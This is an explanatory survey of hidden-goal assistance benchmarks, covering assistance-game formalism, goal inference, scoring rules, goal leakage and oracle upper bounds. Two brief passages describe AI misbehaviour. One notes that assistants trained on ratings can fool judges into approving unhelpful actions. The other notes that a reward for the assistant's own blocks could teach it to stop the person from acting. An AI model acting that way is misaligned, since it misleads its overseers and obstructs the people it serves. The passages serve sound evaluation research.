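# Hidden-goal benchmarks for AI assistants: testing help when only the person and the evaluator know the goal

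## What the person, the assistant and the evaluator each know

In a hidden-goal benchmark, a person works towards a goal that the AI assistant cannot see, and an evaluator who knows the goal measures how much the assistant helps. The person is sometimes a real participant but more often a program that simulates one, and the evaluator is usually a program too. Researchers have built these tests in gridworlds (small maps made of squares), simulated households and the building game Minecraft. In all of them, the assistant has to start helping before anyone has spelled out what they want.

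*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an episode of this kind. A participant is building a small house in Minecraft, and the game shows them the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the building site. The assistant, a second player on the same site, sees where the blocks are and what the participant does, but not the blueprint. At one point it builds the walls too high. The participant breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then breaks the others. A program that has the blueprint adds a point for every correct placement or removal and subtracts one for every mistake.

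| | Hidden goal | State of the site | The players' actions | Score during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | sees it | sees it | sees them | can work it out from the goal |
| Assistant | does not see it | sees it | sees them | does not see it |
| Evaluator | sees it | sees it | sees them | computes it |

The last column matters as much as the first, because an assistant that could read the score after each block could find the house by trial and error, without understanding the person. Some theoretical work does give the assistant this kind of feedback. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) has the person and the assistant play many short rounds. The goal may change between rounds, and the assistant learns the reward at the end of each. That is a reasonable model of a long working relationship with feedback,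 but in the house-building episode the person's behaviour is the only evidence about the goal.

During training, Laidlaw and colleagues give their learning algorithm full access to the goal houses, which it uses to teach a neural network to predict a house from a player's actions. They test the assistant on a separate set of houses, so it starts with a good idea of what houses tend to look like but doesn't know which one the person wants.

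### The assistance game

The usual mathematical model of this situation is the assistance game, a two-player game in which the person and the assistant share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by the following parts (H stands for the human, and R, in the names of actions and policies, for the robot):

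- S, the set of possible states of the world. In the Minecraft case a state records every block and the position of both players.
- AH and AR, the actions open to the person and to the assistant.
- T(s′ | s, aH, aR), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take actions aH and aR.
- Θ, the goal set, which contains all the goals the assistant treats as possible. The Greek letter θ stands for the one the person actually has.
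- R(s, aH, aR; θ), the reward that both players receive for a step.
- P0(s, θ), the prior: a probability distribution over starting states and goals, which both players know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, an initial state and a goal are drawn at random from the prior, and only the person sees the goal. At every step, the person and the assistant both see the current state, choose their actions, and then see each other's actions. The goal θ doesn't have to be a blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a programming task it could be the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

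A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Laidlaw and colleagues write the person's policy as πH(aH | s, θ), the probability of each action given the state s and the goal θ. The assistant's policy is πR(aR | h), where h is the history of all states and actions so far, including the current state. It leaves out θ because the assistant cannot see the blueprint. It uses the history because the current state alone can leave out evidence about the goal. For example, a wall three blocks high looks the same whether the person has just removed a fourth block or has not yet added one, but only in the first case does the assistant have reason to leave the wall alone.

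Any pair of policies has an expected return,

J(πH, πR) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, aH_t, aR_t; θ) ],

the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, averaged over the goals and starting states that chance might draw and over any randomness in the play. Because the return averages over goals, a good assistant in this sense may do badly on an unusual goal if that lets it do better on common ones.

Definitions differ on the order in which the person and the assistant act, and this changes what the assistant knows when it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have both choose at the same time. In other versions, they take turns or the person goes first, so the assistant can respond to an action it has just seen.

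### Responding to a fixed person

Two players who adapt to each other are hard to analyse and harder to benchmark, so Laidlaw and colleagues begin by fixing the person's policy. They then look for a best response to it, meaning an assistant policy πR that makes J(πH, πR) as large as possible for that πH. The best response depends on the person's policy, so one that suits a quick, tidy builder can be a poor response to a builder who wanders about and changes course.

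Once πH is fixed, the person becomes part of the environment from the assistant's point of view. The assistant acts, the person responds with probabilities that depend on the state and θ, the world changes, and the assistant acts again. The two-player problem therefore becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent makes a series of decisions without seeing part of the state, here θ.

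*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a separate decision problem for each possible goal, all with the same states and actions. The assistant starts each episode in a randomly chosen problem and stays in it until the end, without being told which one it is. Benchmarks use an oracle assistant, which is told the goal, as an upper reference point. It has no uncertainty about the goal, so it faces only an ordinary planning problem.

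Even with a single unknown that never changes, the assistant's problem is not much easier in the worst case than POMDPs in general. Fern and colleagues prove that choosing the assistant's actions optimally is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect on the world, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for problems in this class. Their proof, though, relies on a person whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the episode is over. They call such cases pathological and expect that people doing ordinary tasks will often reveal their goals early. Benchmark designers have to hope so too, because if nobody could infer the goal in time, every assistant would look equally bad.

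### Belief and how it changes

The assistant's belief is its probability distribution over the goal set, given what it has observed so far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that in some optimal pair of policies, the assistant uses only this belief and the current state, and the person uses those plus their own knowledge of θ, so the assistant can forget the rest of the history.

Bayes' rule gives the update. After a series of observed actions,

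P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × the product of P(action | state, g),

where g is any goal in the goal set and the sign ∝ means that the assistant rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each action shifts belief towards the goals that made that action likely. When the assistant can see only the effect of an action, a moved chair for instance, Fern and colleagues have it add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have produced that effect.

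Take a person who is walking to one of two places, A or B, with each equally likely at first. Suppose that a step towards A has probability 0.9 if the goal is A, and 0.5 if the goal is B, perhaps because the path to B winds about. After one step towards A, the belief in A is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64.

A second such step raises it to 0.76 and a third to 0.85. If the person's fourth step leads away from A, an action with probability 0.1 under goal A and 0.5 under goal B, the belief falls to 0.54, reversing almost all of the increase from the first three steps.

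The assistant should consider the stakes as well as its belief about the goal before it acts. Suppose opening a door on the way to A saves the person one step if the goal is A and adds two steps if it is B. When the assistant's belief in A is 0.64, opening the door loses about 0.07 of a step on average, so the assistant should wait. After the second step towards A, opening the door saves about 0.29 of a step on average, so the assistant should open it. Fern and colleagues choose actions using this kind of average, weighting the value of each action under each goal by the belief in that goal. This method often leads the assistant to do nothing while the goal is unclear. It also gives no credit to actions that only gather information, such as asking a question.

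All these numbers depend on P(action | state, g), a model of the person that can be wrong. If the assistant had assumed that someone heading for B steps towards A only one time in ten, the same three steps would have raised its belief in A above 0.99.

The problem can persist even when the person never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work through a task with two possible block shapes. At one point, the person can place the next block at the side or on top. Only the side is right for the shape the person wants, while both positions are equally good for the rival shape. The assistant assumes that the person always makes a best move and ignores being watched. If the assistant initially gives the wanted shape probability b, seeing a block placed at the side raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b). A starting value of 0.25 rises to 0.4,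 which is still below one half, so the assistant goes on to complete the rival shape. If the starting value is below one third, no block the person could place would stop the assistant from doing this.

To remedy this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose having the assistant assume that people choose their actions partly to be understood. Someone who wanted the rival shape could have shown it by building upwards, so the assistant can now take a block at the side as clear evidence for the other shape. They prove that in a restricted class of games this assumption lets the assistant identify the goal in a single step. Earlier work objected that such an assistant's performance may suffer more when it is wrong about whether the person means to teach it. They acknowledge this objection but reply that the assistant at least becomes more responsive to what the person does.

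The simulated person's policy is a large part of what a benchmark tests. If the simulated person behaves exactly as the assistant's model of the person predicts, the test leaves out a source of error that would occur with real users.

### Two origins

The formalism has two starting points, which treat the person differently. In an earlier conference version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues modelled help as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state is the person's goal. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the name "hidden-goal MDP" for such problems, an MDP being the fully observable version of a POMDP. The 2014 journal article developed the formalism and tested it on human subjects. This line of work treats the person as part of the environment, with a policy that need not be optimal and that the assistant can learn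 from experience.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone is trying to achieve by watching them do it. They made the person a player. Since both players want the same reward, the person has a reason to teach, even if the immediate task goes less well. In one of their examples, a robot learns from a demonstration which parts of a map are valuable. An expert who simply collects the reward heads for the best spot, and the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. A demonstration that visits several good spots collects reward less efficiently but gives the robot a better estimate of the whole map.

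Benchmarks tend to mix the two. Laidlaw and colleagues use the two-player notation but fix the person's policy, which makes the person part of the environment again. For simplicity, they also let that policy depend only on the state and the goal. Such a person can break a wrong block but cannot adjust a hint to what the assistant has learned so far.

### Why the evaluator needs a goal

An evaluator seldom knows a real user's goal, θ, so a test that specifies one needs justification. The first reason to specify it is that it makes methods easier to compare. Researchers who work on assistance measure success in different ways. *A decision theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* points out that a designer of recommendation systems might optimise for clicks, and a designer of adaptive interfaces for the time a task takes, which makes it hard to tell whose approach serves users better.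 When the goal is known, the evaluator can measure how much of the house is finished and how many blocks the person had to handle, whether the assistant is a trained network, a program that imitates human helpers, or an expert human player.

The second reason concerns ratings, the obvious alternative. Much of the training of AI assistants now relies on people judging responses, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue that judges can be fooled into approving unhelpful actions, which rewards an assistant for seeming useful. A score based on the goal does not depend on anyone's impression. In the programming case, an assistant that persuaded the user that faulty code was finished would still fail the tests the user had never seen. Laidlaw and colleagues also collect ratings from their participants, but those ratings do not affect the count of blocks.

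Knowing the goal also helps the evaluator find the cause of a failure. If the assistant keeps an explicit belief about the goal, the evaluator can check how much probability it gave to the true goal at each step. The evaluator can then tell whether the assistant misunderstood what the person wanted or understood it and helped badly. A low rating from a dissatisfied user would not distinguish these cases.

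## Choosing the hidden goals and the score

The designer of a hidden-goal benchmark has to decide which goals are possible, how often each occurs, what the assistant sees, what to hold out for testing, and how to score the help. Any of these decisions can make the assistant's job much easier, sometimes by accident. The three environments below differ most in their goals, which range from a single square on a map to a complete house.

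### Reaching a square

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses a gridworld where the person's goal is to reach one particular square. The simulated person walks greedily, always heading straight for the goal. Heavy blocks stand in the way, and only the assistant can move them, each to a free square next to it. The paper concentrates on two starting positions where the person cannot move without help. In one, the person stands in a corner behind two blocks. In the other, the person stands in the middle of the grid with a block on each side.

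The assistant sees the blocks and the person but not the goal, which Du and colleagues draw at random in each of 100 trials. They also vary which squares the assistant considers possible goals. One version considers every square. Another considers only two, and they test it both with the true goal among the two and with the true goal missing. Leaving out the true goal reproduces a risk outside the laboratory, where nobody can be sure that an assistant's list of goals includes what a person wants.

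A trial counts as a failure if the person has not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. Successful trials take fewer than ten steps on average, so in practice this limit catches trials that have got stuck. Du and colleagues explain that a trial gets stuck when the assistant moves a block onto the goal and the person stops beside it and waits. Waiting gives the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so it never moves the block away.

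### Putting objects in their places

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called Online Watch-And-Help, set in simulated apartments. Each goal is a list of objects with a number and a location for each, such as two plates, two forks and two wine glasses on the kitchen table. The goals come from five types of household task.

| Task | What the person wants | Possible goals |
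|---|---|---|
| Set the table | the same number (1 to 3) of plates, forks and either water glasses or wine glasses, on the kitchen table or coffee table | 12 |
| Fill the dishwasher | 3 to 7 objects from among forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
| Stock the fridge | 3 to 7 objects from among salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | the same number (1 to 3) of salmon, apples and either cupcakes or puddings, on the kitchen table, coffee table or stove | 18 |
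| Get snacks | a remote control, a condiment and chips on the coffee table | 1 |

The numbers in the last column follow from the descriptions. Setting the table involves three choices of number, two of glass and two of table, which makes 12 goals. For the dishwasher, only the quantity of each kind of object matters. There are 20 ways to choose three objects from the four kinds, 35 ways to choose four, and so on up to 120 ways to choose seven, for a total of 315 goals. The five types together allow 661 goals.

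A goal set does not determine the prior, which is how likely each goal is. Suppose the evaluator picks a task type, with each type equally likely, and then a goal of that type. The single snack goal would come up in a fifth of all episodes, while the 315 dishwasher goals would share another fifth. An assistant that always fetched the chips would then be right far more often than the one time in 661 expected if all goals were equally likely.

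The assistant sees the whole state of the apartment and everything the person does, but nobody tells it the type of task. This is harder than in the benchmark's predecessor, Watch-And-Help (2021), where the assistant first watched a recording of the person carrying out the whole task and then helped with the same goal. Without the recording, the assistant has to work out the goal while the task is under way, which leaves it less time to help.

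Puig and colleagues generate training data by having a planning program play the person, alone, in five apartments. This gives them 6,000 episodes, and they also make a set of 300 to see how well their method works with less data. The test consists of 100 episodes in two other apartments. Each episode lasts at most 250 steps, and they average the results over three runs.

The test apartments are new to the assistant, but most of the goals probably are not. With 6,000 episodes and 661 goals, the average goal appears in about nine training episodes, and no snack episode can have a new goal. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether an assistant can recognise familiar chores in unfamiliar surroundings. That is a sensible test for a household robot, but it gives little evidence of how the assistant would handle a chore it had never seen.

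### Building a house

Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the Minecraft Building Assistance Game in 2025. The goal in this game is a complete house. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block, or place a block of a chosen type.

Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions, but players can only reach nearby blocks, so far fewer are available at any moment. Placing and breaking blocks account for only about 12,000 of these actions (1,100 cells times ten block types, plus 1,100 cells where a player could break something). The total also seems to include giving blocks to the other player, which belongs to a different version of the game.

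In that other version, players have to collect blocks before they can build. Laidlaw and colleagues decided against it because an assistant could help by collecting blocks without knowing what the house looks like. They give both players unlimited blocks instead. Even then, an assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, but it needs specific information to add the final decorations.

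They put the number of possible goals at about 10^400, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work, but this comparison leaves out Online Watch-And-Help, which has 661 goals. The 10^400 figure also counts every way of arranging blocks, nearly all of which would look nothing like a house. In each episode, the program draws the goal from a finite collection of houses from *CraftAssist*, a project for which Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019) asked people to build any house they liked in Minecraft.

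The *CraftAssist* collection has 2,586 houses, close to the 2,500 in the dataset that *Order-Aware Generative Modeling Using the 3D-Craft Dataset* (2019) introduced the same year. The benchmark probably uses fewer, because many *CraftAssist* houses are much larger than the limit of 9 × 8 × 8 cells, which leaves a one-block gap on every side. Laidlaw and colleagues shrink houses that are up to twice the permitted size. They do not report how many houses are in the training set or the test set.

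Twelve well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the right house in a list of all 2,586. Finding one arrangement among 10^400 would take about 1,330 questions. The assistant's task lies somewhere between these two, because it knows what houses are generally like but has no list from which to pick the test house. By this measure, the Minecraft benchmark differs from the household one more because its test goals are new than because of the number of goals in use, which is at most four times as large.

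The assistant's input also records which player last placed or broke a block in each cell, so the assistant can tell the person's work from its own. The two players can communicate only through their actions.

### Scoring the help

Du and colleagues report the percentage of trials in which the person reaches the goal and the mean number of steps in successful trials. Because the mean leaves out failures, it can make a less reliable assistant look faster. With the person in the middle of the grid, an assistant that considers every square succeeds in half of the trials, with a mean of 2.27 steps. An assistant that chooses between two squares, including the right one, always succeeds, with a mean of 2.57. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, the first assistant's mean would be about 501.

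The Minecraft score starts from the edit distance d(s, θ), which is the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state s into the goal house θ. If s′ is the state after both players have acted, the reward for the step is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

Suppose the house is 40 actions from completion. A correct block reduces the distance to 39 and earns 40 − 39 = +1, while a mistake raises it to 41 and earns −1. Laidlaw and colleagues print the two terms in the reverse order, which would reward mistakes, but they write that a correct block earns +1, so they intend the order used here.

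The paper also scores blocks of the wrong type inconsistently. Suppose a cell is empty and the goal has stone there. Placing wood raises the distance from 1 to 2, because someone now has to break the wood before placing the stone. The reward should therefore be −1, but an appendix gives it as 0. Anyone reproducing the score will need to check which rule the published code applies.

If we add up these rewards over an episode without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. So if the person would have finished the house alone, even a perfect assistant adds nothing to the sum. Help raises the total reward only if the players get more done before the episode ends, or if the discount factor (0.95 in Laidlaw and colleagues' training) makes early blocks count more than late ones.

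This is one reason to measure the assistant's contribution separately, and Laidlaw and colleagues report three figures:

- Goal completion is the percentage of the house that the two players complete together.
- The person's action count is the number of blocks that the person places or breaks. Walking does not count, so an assistant that forces the person to take detours pays no penalty here.
- The assistant's share is the percentage of the house that the assistant builds. It can be negative when the assistant does more damage than good, and one of their weaker baselines scored −14.4%.

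A good assistant should reduce the number of actions the person takes while keeping goal completion at least as high as when the person builds alone. If both actions and completion are low, the assistant might only have gotten in the way. Placing a large share of the blocks doesn't prove that the assistant helped either. While tuning a baseline, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn that this could teach an assistant to stop the person from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

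None of these figures shows directly whether the assistant has understood the goal. For this, Puig and colleagues use an F1 score, which compares the predicted goal with the true one. It combines precision (the fraction of the prediction that is correct) with recall (the fraction of the true goal that the prediction includes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the person wants two plates, two forks and two wine glasses on the kitchen table, and the assistant predicts only the plates and the forks. If we count each object separately, precision is 1 because all four predicted objects are right, and recall is 4/6. The F1 score is 0.8.

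A prediction can score badly and still lead to useful help. If the assistant predicts all six objects but wrongly predicts that they go on the coffee table, its F1 score is 0, because each item in the goal includes a location. It could still bring the plates to the person, who knows where they go. Puig and colleagues' assistant does this when it is unsure of the location. Conversely, an assistant that reaches a perfect F1 score just before the person finishes has identified the goal too late to help much, so Puig and colleagues plot the score over the course of the task.

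### What a speedup means

The main score in Online Watch-And-Help is the speedup. Puig and colleagues define it as

speedup = L_alone / L_helped − 1,

where L_alone is the number of steps the person needs alone and L_helped the number with the assistant. If help cuts a task from 100 steps to 80, the speedup is 100/80 − 1 = 0.25, but the time saving is only 20%. A speedup of 1 means that the task takes half as long, and a negative speedup means that the assistant slowed the person down.

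The average of this score can be misleading because the score treats gains and losses differently. Suppose an assistant cuts one task from 100 steps to 50 and lengthens another from 100 steps to 200. The speedups are 1 and −0.5, so the average is 0.25, even though the two tasks together now take 250 steps instead of 200. An evaluator who also reports the total number of steps would catch this.

In their study with human participants, Laidlaw and colleagues instead divide the number of blocks a participant handles with the assistant by the number the same participant handles alone. If a participant handles 100 blocks alone and 80 with the assistant, the ratio is 0.8, and lower is better. Dividing by each participant's own figure adjusts for differences in skill and house size.

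*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to infer goals and tests them in Online Watch-And-Help and in an adapted version of Construction, an existing gridworld. Its formula for speedup looks the same as Puig and colleagues', but in the simulated tests the reference time is how long the person takes when the helper stands still. This will usually be close to the time the person needs alone, but in a narrow passage a motionless helper could block the way, which would lengthen the reference time and make active help look better.

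Zhang and colleagues also give their results as percentages, so their best household figure, 19.1, corresponds to 0.191 on Puig and colleagues' scale. Even after this conversion, the two papers' results are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues use 16 test episodes instead of 100, leave out the snack task, and describe their household setting as only partly observable, whereas Puig and colleagues let both players see everything.

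### How a goal can leak

A hidden goal leaks if the assistant can learn about it other than by watching the person act. The crudest leak is a programming error. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same type of neural network for the simulated person and the assistant, and its input has a place for the goal house, which should be filled in only for a player allowed to see it. Nothing suggests they made a mistake here, but anyone building on such a design should check. One check is to start two episodes from the same state with the same random seed but different hidden goals. The assistant should behave identically in both until the person acts.

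The starting state can also reveal the goal. If the designer of a household test stocked each kitchen with only the objects the person would need, an assistant could infer the goal from those objects. To test for this, the evaluator can ask the assistant to predict the goal before the person has moved, and compare the result with a guess based only on how common each goal is. If the assistant does clearly better, the starting state contains information about the goal. This is not always a fault, since dirty plates on a real table are a good reason to think the person wants to load the dishwasher, but the designer should know how much of the score comes from it.

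A narrow prior has a similar effect, because it leaves the assistant with little to infer. When Du and colleagues' assistant has to choose between two squares, one of which is the goal, it could be right half of the time by guessing. With the person in the middle of the grid, its success rate falls from 100% to 55% when the true goal is not one of the two squares, which shows how much it relies on that short list.

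Designers can also narrow the prior through instructions. Zhang and colleagues' household prompt lists the five possible tasks, the kinds of object and the possible locations, and specifies that all the objects go to the same place. Puig and colleagues give their assistant no such list, but a network trained on 6,000 episodes can learn the same regularities. Comparisons between assistants are unfair when only some of them have this information.

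This may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' gridworld, where the person wants to put two of eight objects next to each other. They tell their own model that the person always fetches the nearer of the two objects first, which is how they programmed the simulated person. They report that the prompts for the untrained baseline models left out this constraint. If the person heads for the third-nearest object, the hint rules out the two nearest, which leaves five candidates for the second object instead of seven. To find out how much of their model's advantage comes from the hint, an evaluator could give it to every model or to none.

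Finally, test goals can turn up in training. Exact copies are easy to find, but near copies can distort the results almost as much. Two people who build a small house in Minecraft may well produce nearly the same box with a door, and shrinking large houses removes some of the detail that distinguishes them. To check for this, the evaluator can use the edit distance to find the most similar training house for each test house, then see whether the assistant helps more when the two are close. In the household benchmark, a designer could withhold certain combinations from training, such as all goals with wine glasses on the coffee table, and report the results for those separately.

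The same caution applies to places and people. Zhang and colleagues write that they use different apartments for training and testing, but their appendix lists apartment 3 under both. If the list is right, the overlap could help the model predict where the person will look for things, though it would not reveal any goal. In Laidlaw and colleagues' human study, each participant builds the same house several times, so an assistant that remembered an earlier round would already know the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues state that none of the assistants, including the human expert, had seen the houses before.

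## The assistant that is told the goal: what an upper bound measures

A speedup or a count of blocks is hard to interpret without knowing how much help was possible. If an assistant shortens a task by a fifth, that may be nearly all the time it could have saved, or only a small part of it. Benchmark designers therefore run an oracle assistant, which knows the hidden goal from the start, and use its result as the upper bound.

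The simplest way to build an assistant that is told the goal is to take the assistant under test and replace its belief with certainty about the true goal. The planner, the available actions, the simulated person and the time limit all stay the same, so any difference in the result comes from not knowing the goal. This is easy when the assistant has a separate planner that takes a goal as input. A single neural network trained without the goal has no belief to replace, so the evaluator has to train a second network with the goal as an extra input, and part of the difference may then come from the training.

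With an oracle and a control that infers nothing, the evaluator can compute a normalised score:

score = (method − control) / (oracle − control).

Each term is an average over the same episodes. The assistant scores 0% if it did no better than the control and 100% if it did as well as the oracle. The formula also works for measures where lower is better, such as the number of steps, because both differences are then negative.

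### An example with two doors

In an invented example, a person walks 6 steps to one of two locked doors, each equally likely to be the goal. The first two steps look the same for both doors, and the third reveals which one the person wants. Without help, the person then needs 5 more steps to unlock the door. The assistant needs 2 turns to fetch a key and 4 more to walk to a door and open it. The doors lie in opposite directions from the key.

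| Assistant | What happens | Average steps | Score against the person alone | Score against handing over the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 steps of walking, 5 of unlocking | 11 | 0% | −150% |
| Guesses a door and never revises | 6 steps if right, 11 if wrong | 8.5 | 50% | −25% |
| Hands over the key | unlocking takes the person 2 steps | 8 | 60% | 0% |
| Fetches the key, waits for the third step | the door opens on turn 7 | 7 | 80% | 50% |
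| Oracle | the door opens as the person arrives | 6 | 100% | 100% |

If the control is the person alone, the assistant that waits for the third step scores 80%. This overstates how well it inferred the goal, because just handing over the key scores 60%, and a key is useful whichever door the person wants. If the control is instead this goal-agnostic help, the assistant scores 50%, since knowing the door could have saved two more steps and the assistant saved one of them.

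The stricter control is fairer but makes the score less stable. If the assistant's average of 7 steps is uncertain by half a step either way, its score lies between 70% and 90% when measured against the person alone, and between 25% and 75% when measured against the key-carrier. The second range is wider because the same error is divided by 2 steps instead of 5.

The normalised score also depends on the unit. If we convert the totals to speedups, the assistant that waits has 11/7 − 1 = 0.57 and the oracle has 11/6 − 1 = 0.83, so the normalised score against the person alone falls from 80% to 69%. Reports should therefore state the control and the unit with any normalised score.

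### Why an assistant falls short of the oracle

An assistant can fall short because it infers the goal badly, because it makes poor use of a good belief, or because the person's actions did not reveal the goal in time. The last of these explains the whole gap between 7 steps and 6 in the example, since no assistant that starts without the goal can average fewer than 7. It could guess which door the person wants and set off on turn 3, but a wrong guess would lose that turn and another walking back. It would finish in either 6 steps or 8, which still averages 7. So 80% is the highest score an assistant could earn here without being told the goal, and an evaluator would be wrong to attribute the missing 20% to bad inference.

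The other two causes can produce identical results. Suppose one assistant fetches the key at once but recognises the door only after the person's fifth step. Another recognises the door after the third step, as early as possible, but goes for the key only then. Both open the door on turn 9. Comparing them with the oracle doesn't distinguish them, because both would have finished in 6 turns if they had known the goal from the start. The evaluator could instead give each planner the best belief that the person's actions support at each step. The first assistant would then finish in 7 turns, while the second would still take 9.

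*Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an older household benchmark, has results that bear on this distinction. It simulated a person with physical limitations, who might be unable to lift a heavy object or open a microwave. The assistant could see neither the person's current goal nor their limitations. Cao and colleagues left out the combinations of task and limitation in which the person could have finished alone, and they stopped each episode after 30 steps.

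| Assistant | Tasks finished | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with the true goal | 59.3% | 16.3 |
| Trained policy with inferred goal and limitations | 48.3% | 24.7 |
| Tree search with a predicted goal | 17.8% | 26.7 |
| Tree search with a random goal | 4.3% | 29.0 |

Tree search here means simulating sequences of actions and choosing the most promising. With the random goal as the control, tree search with a predicted goal has a normalised score of (17.8 − 4.3) / (59.3 − 4.3), or about 25%. The trained policy relies on the same inference network and scores 80%, so much of the tree search's shortfall must come from how it used the inference, although the tree search figures alone suggest that the inference was the problem. Tree search used a single predicted goal, while the trained policy used the network's internal features and had been trained in the environment.

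This reading needs some caution, because Cao and colleagues describe their true-goal planner as a reproduction of the earlier Watch-And-Help benchmark's planner, and it may differ from the tree search that used predictions in more than knowing the goal. The 80% also depends on the measure. The trained policy finishes nearly as many tasks as the true-goal planner but takes much longer, and its normalised score on average steps is only 34%.

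### What the person's actions cannot reveal

In the two-door example the assistant gets the information late, but in other tasks it never does, however carefully the person acts. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove this for the block-building task described earlier, in which the assistant may complete the wrong shape. They call this limit an inference ceiling.

Suppose the assistant is considering two goals, and the person makes a move that is best for both. The wanted goal has k best moves and the rival has m, and every best move for the wanted goal is also a best move for the rival, so k is at most m. A perfectly rational person who ignores the assistant picks at random among the best moves. If the assistant's belief in the wanted goal was b, after seeing the move it becomes

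m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)).

The move multiplies the odds of the wanted goal by m/k. If k and m are equal, the assistant learns nothing. This happens with the first block in the task, which both shapes need and which can go anywhere. At the later choice between the side and the top, k is 1 and m is 2, so the odds double, but a belief of 0.01 rises only to about 0.02.

The result extends to any number of goals. For each goal that the move is best for, the assistant divides the goal's prior probability by the number of best moves for that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The assistant can't become certain of one goal if the move is also best for another goal it considers possible.

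We can calculate how much reward this loses in the same example. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the assistant will add one each. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the rival needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1, so an oracle always earns 2. Suppose the person wants the first shape in a quarter of episodes. As in the earlier calculation, if the person puts a block at the side, the assistant's belief in the first shape rises only to 0.4, so it puts its own block on top. This earns 0 if the person wanted the first shape and 2 if they wanted the rival. The average over all episodes is 1.5.

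With this simulated person, no assistant can do better. If an assistant took a block at the side as a clear signal for the first shape, it would always get that shape right but would spoil the rival shape in half of the episodes where the person wanted it. Its average would fall to 1.25. The missing half point comes from the person's behaviour, so if a benchmark keeps this person fixed, no improvement in the assistant can close the gap to the oracle.

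If the person instead chose their moves partly to be understood, and the assistant expected this, the pair would earn 2 points every time. The person loses nothing by signalling, because both moves were equally good for the rival shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this zero-cost pedagogy, and they use it to identify games in which an assistant can match the oracle without being told the goal. But both players have to change. If only the assistant changes, the result is the 1.25 above, which illustrates the risk of assuming that a person means to teach.

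### Whether the oracle is really an upper bound

An oracle that plans perfectly must do at least as well as any other assistant, because it could always ignore the goal and do whatever the other assistant does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac rely on a version of this argument in their proofs. They calculate the oracle's value as if the person and the assistant were a single planner who knew the goal, and no pair of policies can beat that value.

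The argument fails when the oracle plans only approximately, as benchmark oracles usually do. Cao and colleagues call their true-goal planner an upper bound, but it finishes only 59.3% of tasks. An assistant with a better planner might finish more, even if it had to infer the goal. The 59.3% is therefore a ceiling only for that planner, and the trained policy's score of 80% would fall if someone built a stronger oracle.

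Puig and colleagues report a speedup of 1.29 for the oracle in Online Watch-And-Help's simulated apartments. In a single episode, that would mean finishing in 1/(1 + 1.29), or about 44%, of the steps the person needs alone. The figure is an average over episodes, which can overstate the saving. It is still higher than the speedup of 1 that two equally fast workers would get by splitting a task evenly, so either the oracle also saves the person some walking or a few episodes with very large speedups raise the average.

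This oracle, too, has a different planner from the assistant it is supposed to bound. It uses a standard planner that works towards the final goal, while the planner in Puig and colleagues' assistant also looks for useful intermediate steps, such as handing an apple to a person who is already standing by the fridge. A matching oracle would be easy to build. The assistant plans from 20 predicted goals at a time, so the evaluator could set all 20 to the true goal and change nothing else. Puig and colleagues also did not run an oracle in their trials with human participants, so there is no way to normalise those results.

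#### When the person can say no

An oracle can also fail because the person refuses its help. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that can only make proposals. They point out that a programmer may turn down a large rewrite of their code, even if it is an improvement, because checking it would take too long.

In their main test, the person starts at one end of a short corridor that splits into four branches, and wants to reach the end of one branch. The assistant proposes a place. If the person accepts, they move there, and if they refuse, they stay where they are. The assistant can make five proposals. The chance of acceptance is

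P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρd²]),

where ΔV is how much more the person values the new place than the current one, d is its distance, ρ is how hard the person finds it to judge distant proposals, and κ is how sharply they respond to the difference. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and gives one half when the gain and the penalty are equal.

In the setting they report most fully, κ is 1 and ρ is 0.3. The end of the right branch is 6 steps from the start and worth 9.5 more to the person. The penalty for distance is 0.3 × 36 = 10.8, so if the assistant proposed exactly what the person wanted, the chance of acceptance would be σ(−1.3), or about 21%.

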